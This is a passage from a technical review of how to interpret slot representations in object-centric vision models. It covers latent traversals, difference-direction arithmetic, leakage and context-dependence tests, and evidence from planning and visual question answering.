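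Kabra and colleagues take this as a sign of a well-structured representation. It is at least as much a reason to be cautious about traversals, since the decoder seems to correct the edited slots towards familiar scenes. Their evidence for position also includes a probe on another dataset. It predicted a moving object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.87 from the object's own vector and the time, but with an $R^2$ of −0.06 from the vectors of all the other objects.

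The most complete account of a slot's coordinates comes from van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024), in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*. Their model learns from short videos of squares, ellipses and hearts in all orientations, which an agent can push around. They moved each of its 16 coordinates through 20 values between −1 and 1 and describe what they saw for all of them, including those that seemed to do nothing:

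| Coordinates | Visible effect |
| --- | --- |
| 3 and 9 | Position, along two roughly perpendicular axes at an angle to the pixel grid |
| 4, 6 and 11 | Colour |
| 14 | Size |
| Several | Shape and orientation, mixed together |
| Others | Nothing obvious |

One would expect tilted axes when nothing in training favours horizontal and vertical ones. In this model, a learned function converts each push from image coordinates to slot coordinates, so it can account for any tilt. One can still move an object in a chosen direction if one knows the angle. For example, coordinate 3 might move an object along a line 30 degrees above the horizontal, and coordinate 9 might move it at a right angle to that line. Adding 0.87 to coordinate 3 and subtracting 0.5 from coordinate 9 would then move the object one unit to the right.

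Orientation is harder to edit because no coordinate controls it separately from shape. This may be partly because squares are symmetric, so one coordinate could hardly represent the same rotation for both squares and hearts.

Coordinates without a visible effect may still encode something. Van Bergen and colleagues are almost certain that some of them encode depth. Their traversals changed all the objects at once, so a heart in front of a square stayed in front. Changing one slot at a time would reveal depth wherever two objects overlap.

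A traversal can also miss a property that the slot clearly encodes if that property is spread across several coordinates. This is a bigger problem for Slot Attention than for the four models above, which all descend from the VAE. VAE training penalises departures from a simple distribution. Slot Attention has no such penalty, so there is less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be interpretable.

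### Difference directions

One can measure how a slot changes when a property of its object changes, without guessing which coordinates matter. For example, two images might be identical except that a cube is red in the first and blue in the second. Subtracting the cube's slot in the first image from its slot in the second gives the direction of the change. If slots store colour in the same way for all objects, changing a ball from red to blue should give the same direction.

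In October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues tested this on ordinary slots, before using the result to build a model that divides slots into attribute blocks. Each test uses four images. The first two differ in one attribute of one object. The other two show the same change, from the same old value to the same new one, in an object that differs from the first in at least one other attribute. With a cube and a ball, the two estimates and their cosine are

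$$\delta = s_{\text{blue cube}} - s_{\text{red cube}}, \qquad \delta' = s_{\text{blue ball}} - s_{\text{red ball}}, \qquad \cos(\delta,\delta') = \frac{\delta\cdot\delta'}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\delta'\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For comparison, they computed the cosine for changes to different attributes, such as colour and shape. SLATE+ is their modified version of SLATE.

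| Dataset | Model | Same change | Different attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SlotDiffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA, without its contrastive loss | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The objects in CLEVR-Easy vary in colour, shape and position. CLEVR-Hard adds size and material, and has 137 colours instead of 8. Objects in CLEVR-Tex vary in shape, position and surface material, with 57 possible materials. None of the three includes orientation, and the paper does not list the attributes for MOVi-C. It also reports one average for each model, so a figure of 0.66 could combine an excellent result for colour with a poor one for shape.

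Gandhi and colleagues conclude that this linear structure is inherent to Slot Attention because it appears with several decoders and datasets. The CLEVR results support a shared direction for each change, but they don't show where it comes from. An untrained encoder would be a useful control, as it was for the Atari probes.

### What a cosine of 0.66 allows

To edit a slot, one adds the difference direction to it. Here is a red-to-blue edit with made-up slots of three coordinates. The red cube has the slot $(1,4,2)$ and the blue cube $(4,4,2)$, so $\delta = (3,0,0)$. Now add this to the slot of a red ball:

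$$(1,0,5) + (3,0,0) = (4,0,5)$$

Suppose the encoder produces $(3,2,6)$ for an image of the same ball in blue. The ball's own difference is then $\delta' = (2,2,1)$, which has the same length as $\delta$. The cosine between the two is $6/9 = 0.67$, about the figure for Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy. The edited slot is 2.45 away from the slot of the real blue ball, compared with 3 before the edit, so the edit has closed only 18% of the distance.

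If the two differences have equal length and cosine $c$, the edit leaves the slot at $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times its original distance from the target. This factor is 0.82 when $c = 0.66$ and 1.25 when $c = 0.22$, the MOVi-C figure, so on MOVi-C the edit moves the slot further from its target.

Averaging over many pairs should help. Suppose each difference is the sum of a part common to all objects and a part specific to one object, and the specific parts are unrelated to one another. The cosine $c$ then equals the common part's share of the squared length, which is 66% for Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy and 22% for CODA on MOVi-C. Averaging over many objects cancels the specific parts, so adding the average direction would leave a distance of $\sqrt{1-c}$ times the original, or 0.58 for Slot Attention and 0.88 for CODA.

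How much the remaining gap matters depends on its cause. Some of it may be noise from Slot Attention's random starting slots, and a decoder may ignore that noise. Or the slots may store colour somewhat differently for balls and cubes, so that a shared direction is only an approximation. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low MOVi-C figure to slots that split or merge objects. Encoding the same image twice with different random starts would show how much of the gap is noise.

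Their analysis of how many dimensions each attribute takes up also suggests that the linear picture is approximate. They collected the differences for one attribute, subtracted the mean, and computed the participation ratio from the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the differences vary along each principal axis:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

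If the differences vary equally along $k$ axes and not at all along others, the ratio is $k$. In Slot Attention's 64-dimensional slots on CLEVR-Easy, the ratio was 5.6 for position, 4.9 for colour and 3.7 for shape. In SLATE+ slots on CLEVR-Hard, it was 3.2 for material. These ratios are small compared with the number of dimensions in a slot, which supports the claim that each attribute occupies only a few directions. But if slots were exact sums of one vector per attribute value, the ratio could not exceed 1 for material, which has two values, or 2 for shape, which has three, so the excess must come from noise or from differences that depend on the object.

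The edited pictures look better than one might expect from the cosines. Gandhi and colleagues added difference directions to slots and decoded them with the unchanged slots, and the intended property changed predictably with every type of decoder. They also moved slots along the principal axes of each attribute's differences. On CLEVR-Hard, the main colour axis made objects lighter or darker, and on CLEVR-Tex, two position axes were roughly horizontal and vertical. They show these edits as pictures and do not score them. Perhaps the decoder ignores most of the remaining distance, or corrects for it, as SIMONe's decoder seems to do with shelves.

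### Arithmetic with whole objects

The same kind of arithmetic can test whether slots keep objects apart. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, use four scenes. Scene B is scene A with, say, two blue cubes added, and scene D is scene C with the same cubes added in the same places. If $z$ is the representation of a whole scene, then $z_B - z_A + z_C$ should equal $z_D$. The score compares the size of the error $L$ with the average error for a random scene $\hat D$ in place of D:

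$$\mathrm{COAT} = 1 - \frac{L(z_A,z_B,z_C,z_D)}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}\left[L(z_A,z_B,z_C,z_{\hat D})\right]}$$

An error of 2 against a random average of 8 gives 0.75. A representation could pass by ignoring most of the scene, so D must first fit better than several close but incorrect alternatives. In some of these, a single object has a different colour, material, shape or size. Slot Attention and IODINE both passed this check, which is modest evidence that their slots encode those attributes.

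Their scores were less impressive. A raw-pixel baseline scored 75.5% on the 1,600 test cases, even though the scenes contained heavy overlaps meant to make pixel arithmetic difficult.

| Representation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 75.5% |
| Slot Attention | 48.6% |
| Slot Attention, after removing duplicate slots | 60.7% |
| Slot Attention, after also removing invisible slots | 77.1% |
| IODINE | 47.5% |

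Xie and colleagues traced much of the problem to slots that should have been empty. Slot Attention often assigned two slots to one object, and other slots had contents that did not appear in the image because their masks were zero. Its mask ARI was 95.5% on the same kind of scenes, so that score did not reveal these problems. If two slots hold the same red cube, editing one of them to be blue may leave the cube partly or entirely red.

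COAT tests whether adding an object changes the representation in the same way in every scene. A high score wouldn't show that people can read the attributes. Xie and colleagues confirmed that a list of the objects' true attributes scores 100%, and that it still does after a random invertible linear mixing, which can leave individual coordinates meaningless.

### Training a model to accept edits

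*Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search for directions by making edits part of training. Its method, SlotAug, shifts, rescales or recolours a training image by a known amount. A small network converts that amount into a vector, which the model adds to every slot. After a further small correction, the model decodes the slots and compares the result with the altered image. A user can later edit one object by applying the same operation only to that object's slot.

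The vector for "move right by ten pixels" is the same whatever the object's colour or size, so it acts as a learned difference direction. Training never includes an edit to a single object, but Kim and colleagues argue that the method can still make such edits because each slot attends to one object and the decoder handles slots separately. The method's failures fit this explanation. When slots also attended to other objects, editing one object disturbed the others. Recolouring turned objects grey, probably because the slots had encoded some of the grey background. The method also struggled with SLATE, whose decoder combines all the slots.

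SlotAug shows that slots can be trained to accept edits to named properties. It is weaker evidence about ordinary slots, because its training uses exact labels for changes in position, size and colour, even though the objects themselves are unlabelled. Image processing can't easily alter shape and material, so those edits required labelled pairs of rendered images.

Repeated edits revealed a weakness that single pictures would not show. In 100 scenes, Kim and colleagues edited an object and then reversed the edit, and did this eight times. In the simplest version of SlotAug, the object's colour drifted even when the instruction was only to move it, and the error between the final and original slots was 50.8. Training the model to return to the original slot reduced this error to 0.25 and the error in the object's position from 0.14 to 0.01. Even then, an object could lose its colour when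 the user moved it further than any shift used in training.

They also scored edits against 1,500 rendered examples of the correct result, which few studies of slots do. For the full version, the squared pixel error was 0.0008 for plain reconstructions and 0.0035 for edited images, so the edits were well short of perfect. Pixel error can't show why, since a ball of slightly the wrong size may have the same error as one of slightly the wrong colour.

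### Scoring an edit

A better score measures each property separately. For a red-to-blue edit, a colour classifier trained on labelled images, independently of the slot model, can test whether the decoded object is blue. The classifier should first be shown to recognise blue objects in unedited reconstructions, since one trained on sharp images may fail on blurry ones. Other classifiers can test whether the object's shape, size and material have stayed the same, and comparing masks can show whether its position has. The other objects in the scene should not change either.

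The edit also needs a control, because any large enough change to a slot may alter the colour. The simplest is a random direction of the same length. Suppose a researcher edits 200 red objects and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Added to the slot | Objects that turn blue | Blue, with everything else unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-to-blue direction | 170 | 150 |
| Random direction of equal length | 6 | 2 |
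| Cube-to-ball direction, scaled to equal length | 14 | 1 |

The researcher should report a success rate of 75%, because 20 of the 170 blue objects also changed in some other way. The cube-to-ball direction is a stricter control than a random direction. Real slots differ mainly along a few directions, and a decoder may barely respond to a random one, so an edit can easily outperform the random control. With a diffusion decoder, the researcher should use the same starting noise before and after each edit, and repeat the test with several noise samples. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the noise could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

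Finally, the researcher can feed the edited image back into the encoder and compare the new slot with the edited one. If the ball looks blue but the two slots are far apart, the edit probably produced a slot that the encoder would never output, and the decoder turned it into something familiar. Such an edit shows how the decoder responds to unusual input, which is weaker evidence about how slots normally store colour. A close match is less surprising if the slot model was trained to make this round trip consistent, as in the method of Wiedemer and colleagues.

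Orientation needs a different kind of edit. Suppose a slot stores a heart's angle as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Turning the heart from 0 to 30 degrees changes this pair by $(-0.13, 0.50)$, and turning it from 90 to 120 degrees changes it by $(-0.50, -0.13)$. These differences are perpendicular, although both turns are 30 degrees. No single vector can therefore represent a 30-degree turn from every starting angle, even if the slot stores orientation perfectly. A fair test would compare differences only between pairs with the same starting angle, or fit a rotation of the slot's coordinates and score the result with an angle error that allows for the object's symmetry.

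## Altering the image and watching which slots change

Altering the image instead of the slot tests the encoder without a decoder. A researcher encodes an image, changes either one object or everything around it, and encodes the altered image. The researcher then matches each old slot with the new slot for the same object and measures the distance between them. If a cube turns from red to blue, its slot should change and the other slots should stay the same.

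The distances below are invented. The scene contains a cube and a ball, and the model has three slots.

| Model | Object recoloured | Cube's slot | Ball's slot | Third slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | None, new random starting slots | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean | Cube | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean | Ball | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| With leakage | Cube | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| With leakage | Ball | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
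| With fragmentation | Cube | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| With fragmentation | Ball | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Recolouring only the cube doesn't reliably distinguish leakage from fragmentation, because two slots change in both cases. Recolouring the ball as well distinguishes them. In leakage, the ball's slot responds to both objects, whereas in fragmentation the third slot responds only to the cube, because it holds part of the cube.

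A change in a neighbouring object's slot is not always a fault, because editing one object can change how another looks. Recolouring the cube also changes its reflection in a metal ball, and moving the cube may hide part of the ball. Changing only the pixels inside the cube's outline avoids this problem but makes the image less realistic.

### Movement without any change, and matching

Slot Attention starts from random slots, so encoding the same image twice gives slightly different results. The researcher needs to measure this difference before attributing a change in the slots to a change in the image. This measurement needs new random draws of the starting slots, because reordering the same ones only reorders the final slots, according to the survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024).

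Let $s_j$ be the slot for object $j$ in the original image and $s'_j$ its slot in the altered one, and let $\mu_j$ and $\mu'_j$ be their averages over random starts. Let $B_j$ be the mean squared distance between two encodings of the original image, and $B'_j$ the same for the altered image. If all the starts are independent, then

$$\lVert\mu'_j-\mu_j\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert s'_j-s_j\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,(B_j+B'_j)$$

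Suppose the ball's slot moves by a mean squared distance of 0.5 when the cube changes colour. If encoding either image twice also gives 0.5, the new colour has not shifted the ball's average slot. Using the same starting slots for both images reduces the noise with less computation, but the result then holds only for those starting slots.

Matching slots can also go wrong. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with identical balls in a symmetrical arrangement. Turning the arrangement by 90 degrees puts each ball in its neighbour's place but leaves the image unchanged, so the encoder must output the same slots as before. During the turn, slots must therefore have switched from one ball to another. If a researcher matches slots by similarity, the balls can seem not to have moved.

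Matching each slot to a labelled object by its mask is safer when the masks are good. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) could not do this on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, because the slot masks of two video models overlapped the labelled objects by at most 0.075, where 1 is a perfect overlap.

### Changing one attribute

*EditCLEVR* applies the design to rendered scenes of three to six objects, in which one object changes colour, material, size or shape. It scales every object vector to length one and measures how far each moves. It also renders some scenes twice with no edit, changing only the renderer's random seed. The last column of the table gives the share of edits for which linear probes predict the new value correctly and none of their other predictions change, for any object.

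| Object vectors | Edited object moves most | Edited object's share of all movement | Mean movement without an edit | Only the edited attribute changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot Attention | 57.3% | 43.7% | 0.073 | 12.5% |
| DINOSAUR | 79.9% | 37.4% | 0.116 | 69.4% |
| DINO features averaged over DINOSAUR's masks | 33.1% | 23.6% | 0.070 | 21.0% |
| DINO features averaged over true masks | 90.5% | 38.6% | 0.240 | 85.6% |

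If all objects moved equally, the edited object's share of the movement would average about 24%. Both slot models do better than that, but more than half of the movement is still in the slots of objects that did not change. The control suggests that rendering noise could explain this without any leakage. If each unedited Slot Attention slot moves by 0.073, as it does without an edit, and the edited slot moves by 0.19, the edited object's share would average 44%, almost exactly the reported figure. It is unclear whether the edited pairs contain as much rendering noise as the unedited ones, so we can't tell from the scores how much leakage there is.

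Averaging DINO features over DINOSAUR's masks gives the vectors in the table that change least without an edit, but they barely distinguish the edited object from the others. Stability is therefore not a strength by itself. DINOSAUR's own slots distinguish the edited object far better with the same masks, so mask quality doesn't determine what the vectors contain.

Slot Attention's 12.5% is also hard to interpret because the probe makes 16 predictions per image, four for each of four objects, and one unstable prediction fails the whole scene.

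*EditCLEVR* would miss most fragmentation, because it matches one slot to each object and ignores the rest. In the invented example, the cube's slot accounts for 95% of the movement in the two matched slots in the clean model, and 93% when the cube is fragmented. Counting the third slot lowers the 93% to 48%.

### Moving or turning one object

*EditCLEVR* has no edits to position or orientation, and tests that move or turn one object and measure every slot are rare. Mansouri and colleagues generated image pairs that differ by this kind of change, but used them for training. Their loss depends only on the pair of slots that best fits the change, so it can be low even if other slots also changed.

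One of their baselines, a variant of Slot Attention trained only to reconstruct images, encoded orientation in a form that a linear predictor could read. After training it, they fitted a linear regression from its slots to the true properties. The regression scored 1.0 on both flat shapes and rendered solids, even when the properties included rotation as well as position, colour and size. The angles probably covered less than a full turn, since the jump from 359 degrees to 0 would otherwise have lowered the score.

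Simulators make it easy to move one object. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (2019) describes a grid world with five objects in which each action moves a single object by one cell. If another object is in the way, nothing moves, so blocked moves can serve as a control in which the image stays the same.

Resani and Shi used a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. They saved the simulator's exact state, ran the simulator forward from that state under two different actions, and encoded both videos with VideoSAUR, a frozen slot model. For each slot, they recorded when the distance between its two versions first passed a threshold. In 79.2% of 5,000 video pairs, one slot passed the threshold before all the others.

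This fits the action changing the agent first and the block only later. But the slots had no object labels, so the figure doesn't show that the first slot to respond was the agent's. The remaining pairs may not be failures, because the agent and the block can both move within one time step if they are already touching.

A similar test could measure orientation without any angle labels. Suppose a slot stores the angle of a shape with $n$ equivalent orientations as a point on a circle of radius $r$, at angle $n\theta$. Turning the shape by $\theta$ then moves the slot by

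$$2r\,\bigl|\sin(n\theta/2)\bigr|$$

When a heart is rotated, the distance between the slot's encodings of the original and rotated images grows until the heart is upside down, then shrinks to zero by the end of a full turn. For a square, the distance peaks at 45 degrees and returns to zero at 90. The change between these zeros is evidence that the slot stores orientation, provided it is larger than the difference between two encodings of the same image. The return to zero is not evidence, because the rotated image is then identical to the original.

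### Giving one object an unseen appearance

Dittadi and colleagues altered one object per scene in ways their models had not seen in training. In some scenes they shifted a random object's colour, and in others they used an image-stylising network to repaint an object in the style of *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. To test an unseen shape, they added a triangle to Multi-dSprites images as an extra object.

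They applied probes trained on ordinary scenes rather than measuring how far the slots moved, and scored the altered object separately from the others. Predictions for the other objects were largely unaffected, while those for the altered object often became much worse.

The drop was measured only on properties that the alteration left unchanged, so colour, for example, was excluded after a colour shift. A cube given an unfamiliar colour keeps its shape and position, but its slot can become less informative about its shape or position. When the colour or shape was new, the masks usually stayed about as good as before, so checking them would reveal little of this loss.

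The probe might have performed poorly because it had never been trained on slots from such objects. Dittadi and colleagues therefore retrained it on slots from the altered scenes, but this did not significantly improve the results, even with larger probes. The encoder seems to have lost information about the altered object, or to have stored it in a form that none of the probes could decode.

The result for the other objects does not rule out leakage. Suppose the ball's slot picks up the cube's new colour but stores it in a different direction from the ball's own colour. A probe can still read the ball's colour correctly, so its score stays the same even though the slot has changed. The test therefore shows only that information about the ball survives a change to the cube.

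### How a clean mask can hide leakage

Leakage can arise before the slots exist. In a vision transformer, attention layers let every image patch take in information from all the others, and Slot Attention receives the patches only after this mixing. Let $b$ and $c$ be vectors that describe the ball and the cube. Suppose the encoder outputs $b+0.3c$ at each of the ball's patches and $c+0.3b$ at each of the cube's. A slot that attends only to the ball's patches takes the average of identical features:

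$$s_{\text{ball}} = b + 0.3c$$

The ball's slot has a perfect mask but also contains part of the cube. If a new colour moves $c$ by 2.0, the slot moves by 0.6, as in the invented table.

Slot Attention can itself add leakage, even if each feature describes only its own patch. A softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, so every slot takes in a little from every patch. The shares also depend on all the slots, so when the cube's slot changes, the shares of every patch change slightly, including those of patches on the ball.

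Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested how mixing affects parts of a single object. In photographs of birds, they averaged a pretrained transformer's features over the head or the wings, then trained linear classifiers to predict attributes of both parts. The classifiers predicted a part's attributes almost as well from the other part's features as from its own.

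Some of this could be legitimate inference, because the colour of a bird's head helps identify its species, and therefore what its wings look like. To separate inference from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues compared this with a version in which the patches of each part can attend only to one another from the start. Head features then can't contain any information about the wings except what can be inferred from the head. The right part had a much clearer advantage in this version, so much of the original overlap came from mixing. Slots built on pretrained transformer features can have the same problem, because Slot Attention also selects regions after the encoder has mixed information between them.

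The same distinction matters for the slot identifiability score of Brady and colleagues, which penalises a slot for predicting other objects and needs no altered images. In photographs, a fork's slot may predict a nearby plate only because forks and plates often occur together. Changing the plate while leaving the fork alone would show whether the fork's slot contains information about the plate itself.

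### Removing everything except the object

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, kept the object and removed its surroundings. They took photographs from COCO with the true object masks, filled everything outside one object with grey, and encoded the result. They then averaged the features over the object's own area and used this vector to search a database of objects from unaltered photographs. A search succeeds if the closest object from another photograph belongs to the same category. They repeated it with the full image, averaging over the same area, and report the ratio:

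$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy with only the object visible}}{\text{accuracy with the full image}}$$

Only pixels outside the object differ between the two searches, so retention would be 100% if the vector described nothing but the object. For ten pretrained encoders without slots, retention ranged from 28% to 67%. The small DINO transformer that *EditCLEVR* uses for its DINOSAUR model retained 32%. A convolutional network, whose deep features also cover large areas of the image, retained 66%, so attention layers are not the only cause of the loss. Average retention rose from 20% for the smallest third of objects to 80% for the largest third.

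Meivar and Avidan also tested a slot model, FT-DINOSAUR, which is DINOSAUR with a fine-tuned encoder. They represented each object by the slot whose mask covered it best, and compared these slots with features from the same encoder averaged over the object's mask. The slots retained 42.5% of their full-image accuracy, and the averaged features retained 33.0%.

The slots' advantage comes entirely from the denominator, accuracy on the full image, which was 11.5 percentage points lower for the slots than for the averaged features. The two kinds of vector tied when only the object was visible. If the tie was exact, these figures imply that both scored about 17% on the object alone, while on full images the slots scored about 40% and the averaged features about 51%. The slots made less use of the surroundings, but they did not represent the object itself any better.

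Some of the accuracy is lost because removing the surroundings removes useful evidence. Without its surroundings, a frisbee's closest match was a cake, an understandable mistake. Meivar and Avidan note that their ratio measures dependence on context, not whether that dependence is harmful. The dependence is a problem for interpretation either way, because if a slot's evidence for "frisbee" comes partly from the surrounding park, a probe that predicts "frisbee" from the slot is not detecting a property of the object alone.

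Besides leakage, another possible cause in a slot model is competition between slots. When grey replaces everything except the object, all the slots compete over that object and a blank area, and several may divide the object between them. The slot with the best mask would then hold only part of it. Counting the slots that cover the object before and after the change would test this.

### Is grey just a strange input?

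Accuracy might fall because encoders rarely receive photographs of an object surrounded by flat grey, rather than because the vector has lost information about the scene.

Meivar and Avidan's analysis partly supports this. Using the encoder DINOv2, they looked at searches that succeeded with the full image but failed when grey replaced the object's surroundings. The replacement reduced the vectors' average cosine similarity to their own category from 0.65 to 0.29, slightly below their similarity to objects on plain backgrounds, which was 0.31. The average included no grey patches, so the encoder must have mixed the grey into the object's patches. This confirms that surroundings affect the vector, but it also means that retention reflects both the loss of the real scene and the addition of a false one.

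They repeated the test with zero-valued pixels, a blurred background and a background with its pixels shuffled. The ten encoders ranked in nearly the same order as with grey each time, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. The amounts retained were less stable; DINOv2 retained 67% with grey, 76% with blur and 63% with shuffled pixels. Shuffling keeps the background's colours but destroys its layout, so the encoder was probably still picking up the scene's rough layout through the blur.

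They also pasted objects into random real photographs, which avoids artificial fills. This test used another dataset, INSTRE, in which a search must find the same individual object, not just one of the same category. All ten encoders lost accuracy, and eight lost at least as much as with the grey fill. Their retention ranged from 60% to 94%. An object in an unrelated scene is still an odd input, but the result suggests that the grey fill alone doesn't explain the loss.

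FT-DINOSAUR was not among the ten encoders in these checks, so its 42.5% was measured with only one kind of fill. Pasting its test objects into real scenes could give a noticeably different figure.

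## Evidence from tasks: planning, question answering and control

Researchers can test slots indirectly by giving them to a system that performs a task, such as stacking blocks or answering questions. If the task requires knowing where an object is, and the system learns about the scene only through the slots, success shows that the slots encode position. But many systems have other sources of information, and many tasks require less information than they seem to.

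### Planning a tower by comparing object vectors

Janner and colleagues generated 60,000 training images with a physics simulator. The images show a block held above a platform with up to four other blocks, and the same scene after the block has dropped and all the blocks have settled. The blocks are cubes, cuboids and triangles that vary in position, colour and orientation.

The model has three parts, which train together. A perception module turns the pixels inside each given outline into an object vector $o_k$ of 256 numbers. A physics module then predicts each vector's value once the blocks have settled:

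$$o_k^{\text{settled}} = o_k + g(o_k) + \sum_{i\neq k} h(o_k, o_i)$$

The network $g$ models what a block does by itself, and the network $h$ models the effect of each other block on it. The third part is the renderer described earlier, which uses the vectors from before and after the fall to draw the scene at each time. The loss compares both drawings with the true images, using the pixels and the features of VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. The gradients therefore pass through a network that learned from category labels, although the blocks themselves have no labels.

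To copy a tower from a picture, the planner first encodes each block in the picture as a vector. It then samples actions, each consisting of a shape, a colour, an orientation and a place to drop the block. For each action, the perception module encodes an image of that block held in that place, and the physics module predicts the block's vector after it lands. The planner scores the action by the distance from this prediction to the nearest goal vector. It searches in five rounds of 1,000 samples, concentrating each round after the first on the region of the previous round's best 10%. It then carries out the action with the smallest distance, removes the matching block from the goal and repeats the search.

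| Planner | Physics | Comparison with the goal | Correct towers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object vectors, no physics module | None | Object vectors | 0% |
| Video prediction without objects | Learned | Whole image, in pixels | 24% |
| True simulator | Exact | Whole image, in pixels | 71% |
| Full model | Learned | Object vectors | 76% |
| True simulator with object masks | Exact | One object at a time, in pixels | 92% |

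The true simulator's physics is exact, but the simulator did slightly worse than the learned model when it compared whole images. It often began by dropping one large block over an area that should have held several small ones, which reduces the pixel error but ruins the tower. Object masks largely fixed this, so much of the learned model's advantage seems to come from comparing one object at a time.

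The best planner in the table compared pixels and used no learned vectors. Good planning therefore requires only that differences in shape, colour and position affect the measured distance to the goal, not that a person or even a linear probe can read those properties from a vector.

Janner and colleagues counted a tower as correct if the largest error for any block, in position, identity and colour, stayed below a threshold. They did not score orientation. A badly turned block may still land in the wrong place or bring down the tower, but the 76% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors encode orientation. The paper reports no property probes or traversals, so all its evidence about what the vectors encode is indirect.

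### A probe run backwards

Janner and colleagues trained a small network, the embedder, to map an action's shape, position, orientation and colour directly to an object vector, because holding every candidate block in front of a real robot's camera would have taken too long. To collect training data, they had the gripper hold each object at 100 positions and recorded the object's true position and the perception module's output at each one. With the embedder, the robot built 17 of 25 towers correctly.

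The embedder is in effect a probe run backwards, since it takes the named properties as input and outputs the vector. Its $R^2$ is therefore the share of the vector's variance that the properties explain, whereas a probe's $R^2$ is the share of a property's variance that the vector explains.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for horizontal position with a variance of 1 and one for shading with a variance of 9. A probe reads the position perfectly, but an embedder given only the position explains just 10% of the vector's variance. If the vector were instead the same for every object, an embedder would predict it without error, but a probe could extract no information about the objects from it.

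An accurate embedder would therefore show that the vectors contain little besides the named properties, which an ordinary probe can't show. Together with an accurate probe, it would be strong evidence for interpretability. But Janner and colleagues report how many towers the robot built, not how accurate the embedder was. They also removed much of the variation that the properties could not explain, by giving every pixel in a block the block's average colour and replacing each noisy outline with the closest one from the simulated training images. The robot's planner also added two pixel-based terms to the distance between vectors, so the 17 towers did not depend on the vectors alone.

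### Answering questions from slots

Question answering can target properties more directly than tower tasks can. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, compared 15 kinds of image representation, including seven slot models. They froze all but two of the representations. They then trained transformers with 2, 5 or 15 layers to choose an answer, given the image representation and an encoding of the question. In total, they trained 684 question-answering models. On CLEVR, a typical question is whether there are fewer spheres than large cylinders.

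For comparison, they trained a model on the questions alone, without images. This baseline is essential for photographs, as two datasets show:

| Input besides the question | GQA | VQA-v2, yes/no and number questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.6% | 49.8% |
| Slot Attention with a larger encoder | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| STEVE, a slot model with a Transformer decoder | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features | 51.1% | 61.3% |
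| DINOv2 features for each patch | 51.3% | 58.4% |

An accuracy of 40.8% on GQA's open-ended questions is weak evidence that slots contain something useful, because the score without any image is only 0.2 points lower. DINOSAUR's slots, by contrast, clearly help, and they do about as well as the DINOv2 features they summarise.

The slots also seem to make some information easier to use. With a two-layer question-answering model, DINOSAUR's slots beat the patch features on GQA and on two of the three synthetic datasets. With five layers or more, the patch features did almost as well. On CLEVR, the slots did slightly worse, which Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute to DINOSAUR's sensitivity to its training settings.

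They also trained ordinary probes on the same representations, using the method of Dittadi and colleagues. They then ranked the representations by probe score and by accuracy on questions. The table gives the rank correlations with overall accuracy:

| Property the probe predicts | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Shape | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
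| Material | 0.80 | 0.95 | No label |
| Colour | 0.25 | No label | 0.60 |
| Horizontal position | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Vertical position | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that property prediction can guide the choice of model with little compute. That is reasonable for most of these properties, but the correlations don't show that the answers depend on the property being predicted. The questions for CLEVRTex never mention material, because its 60 material names did not suit the text encoder, yet the material probe has the highest correlation on that dataset. This is probably because some representations are better overall.

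The results for colour on CLEVR support the same conclusion. For questions that ask for an object's colour, the size probe predicts the ranking better (0.81) than the colour probe (0.54). Perhaps most of the representations encode CLEVR's eight colours about equally well, so the harder part of answering is finding the object in question.

Mask quality did not reliably predict accuracy. On CLEVRTex, STEVE had poor masks and the worst reconstructions of the slot models, but the second-best accuracy. Dittadi and colleagues, however, found that better masks went with better probe scores. The results may differ because the two kinds of predictor use the slots differently. A probe reads one slot at a time, so it does worse when an object's information is split across slots. The question-answering transformer receives all the slots together and can combine that information, so its success is evidence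 about the whole set of slots rather than any single slot.

None of the synthetic questions concern orientation.

### Slots as input to a language model

Training a new transformer for every set of questions is slow. Singh and colleagues instead give the slots to a language model, either Phi-2 or the larger Qwen2-7B. A two-layer network, the connector, converts each slot into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. They first train the connector alone on 558,000 examples, then train it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. The resulting system can answer questions from many benchmarks without further training.

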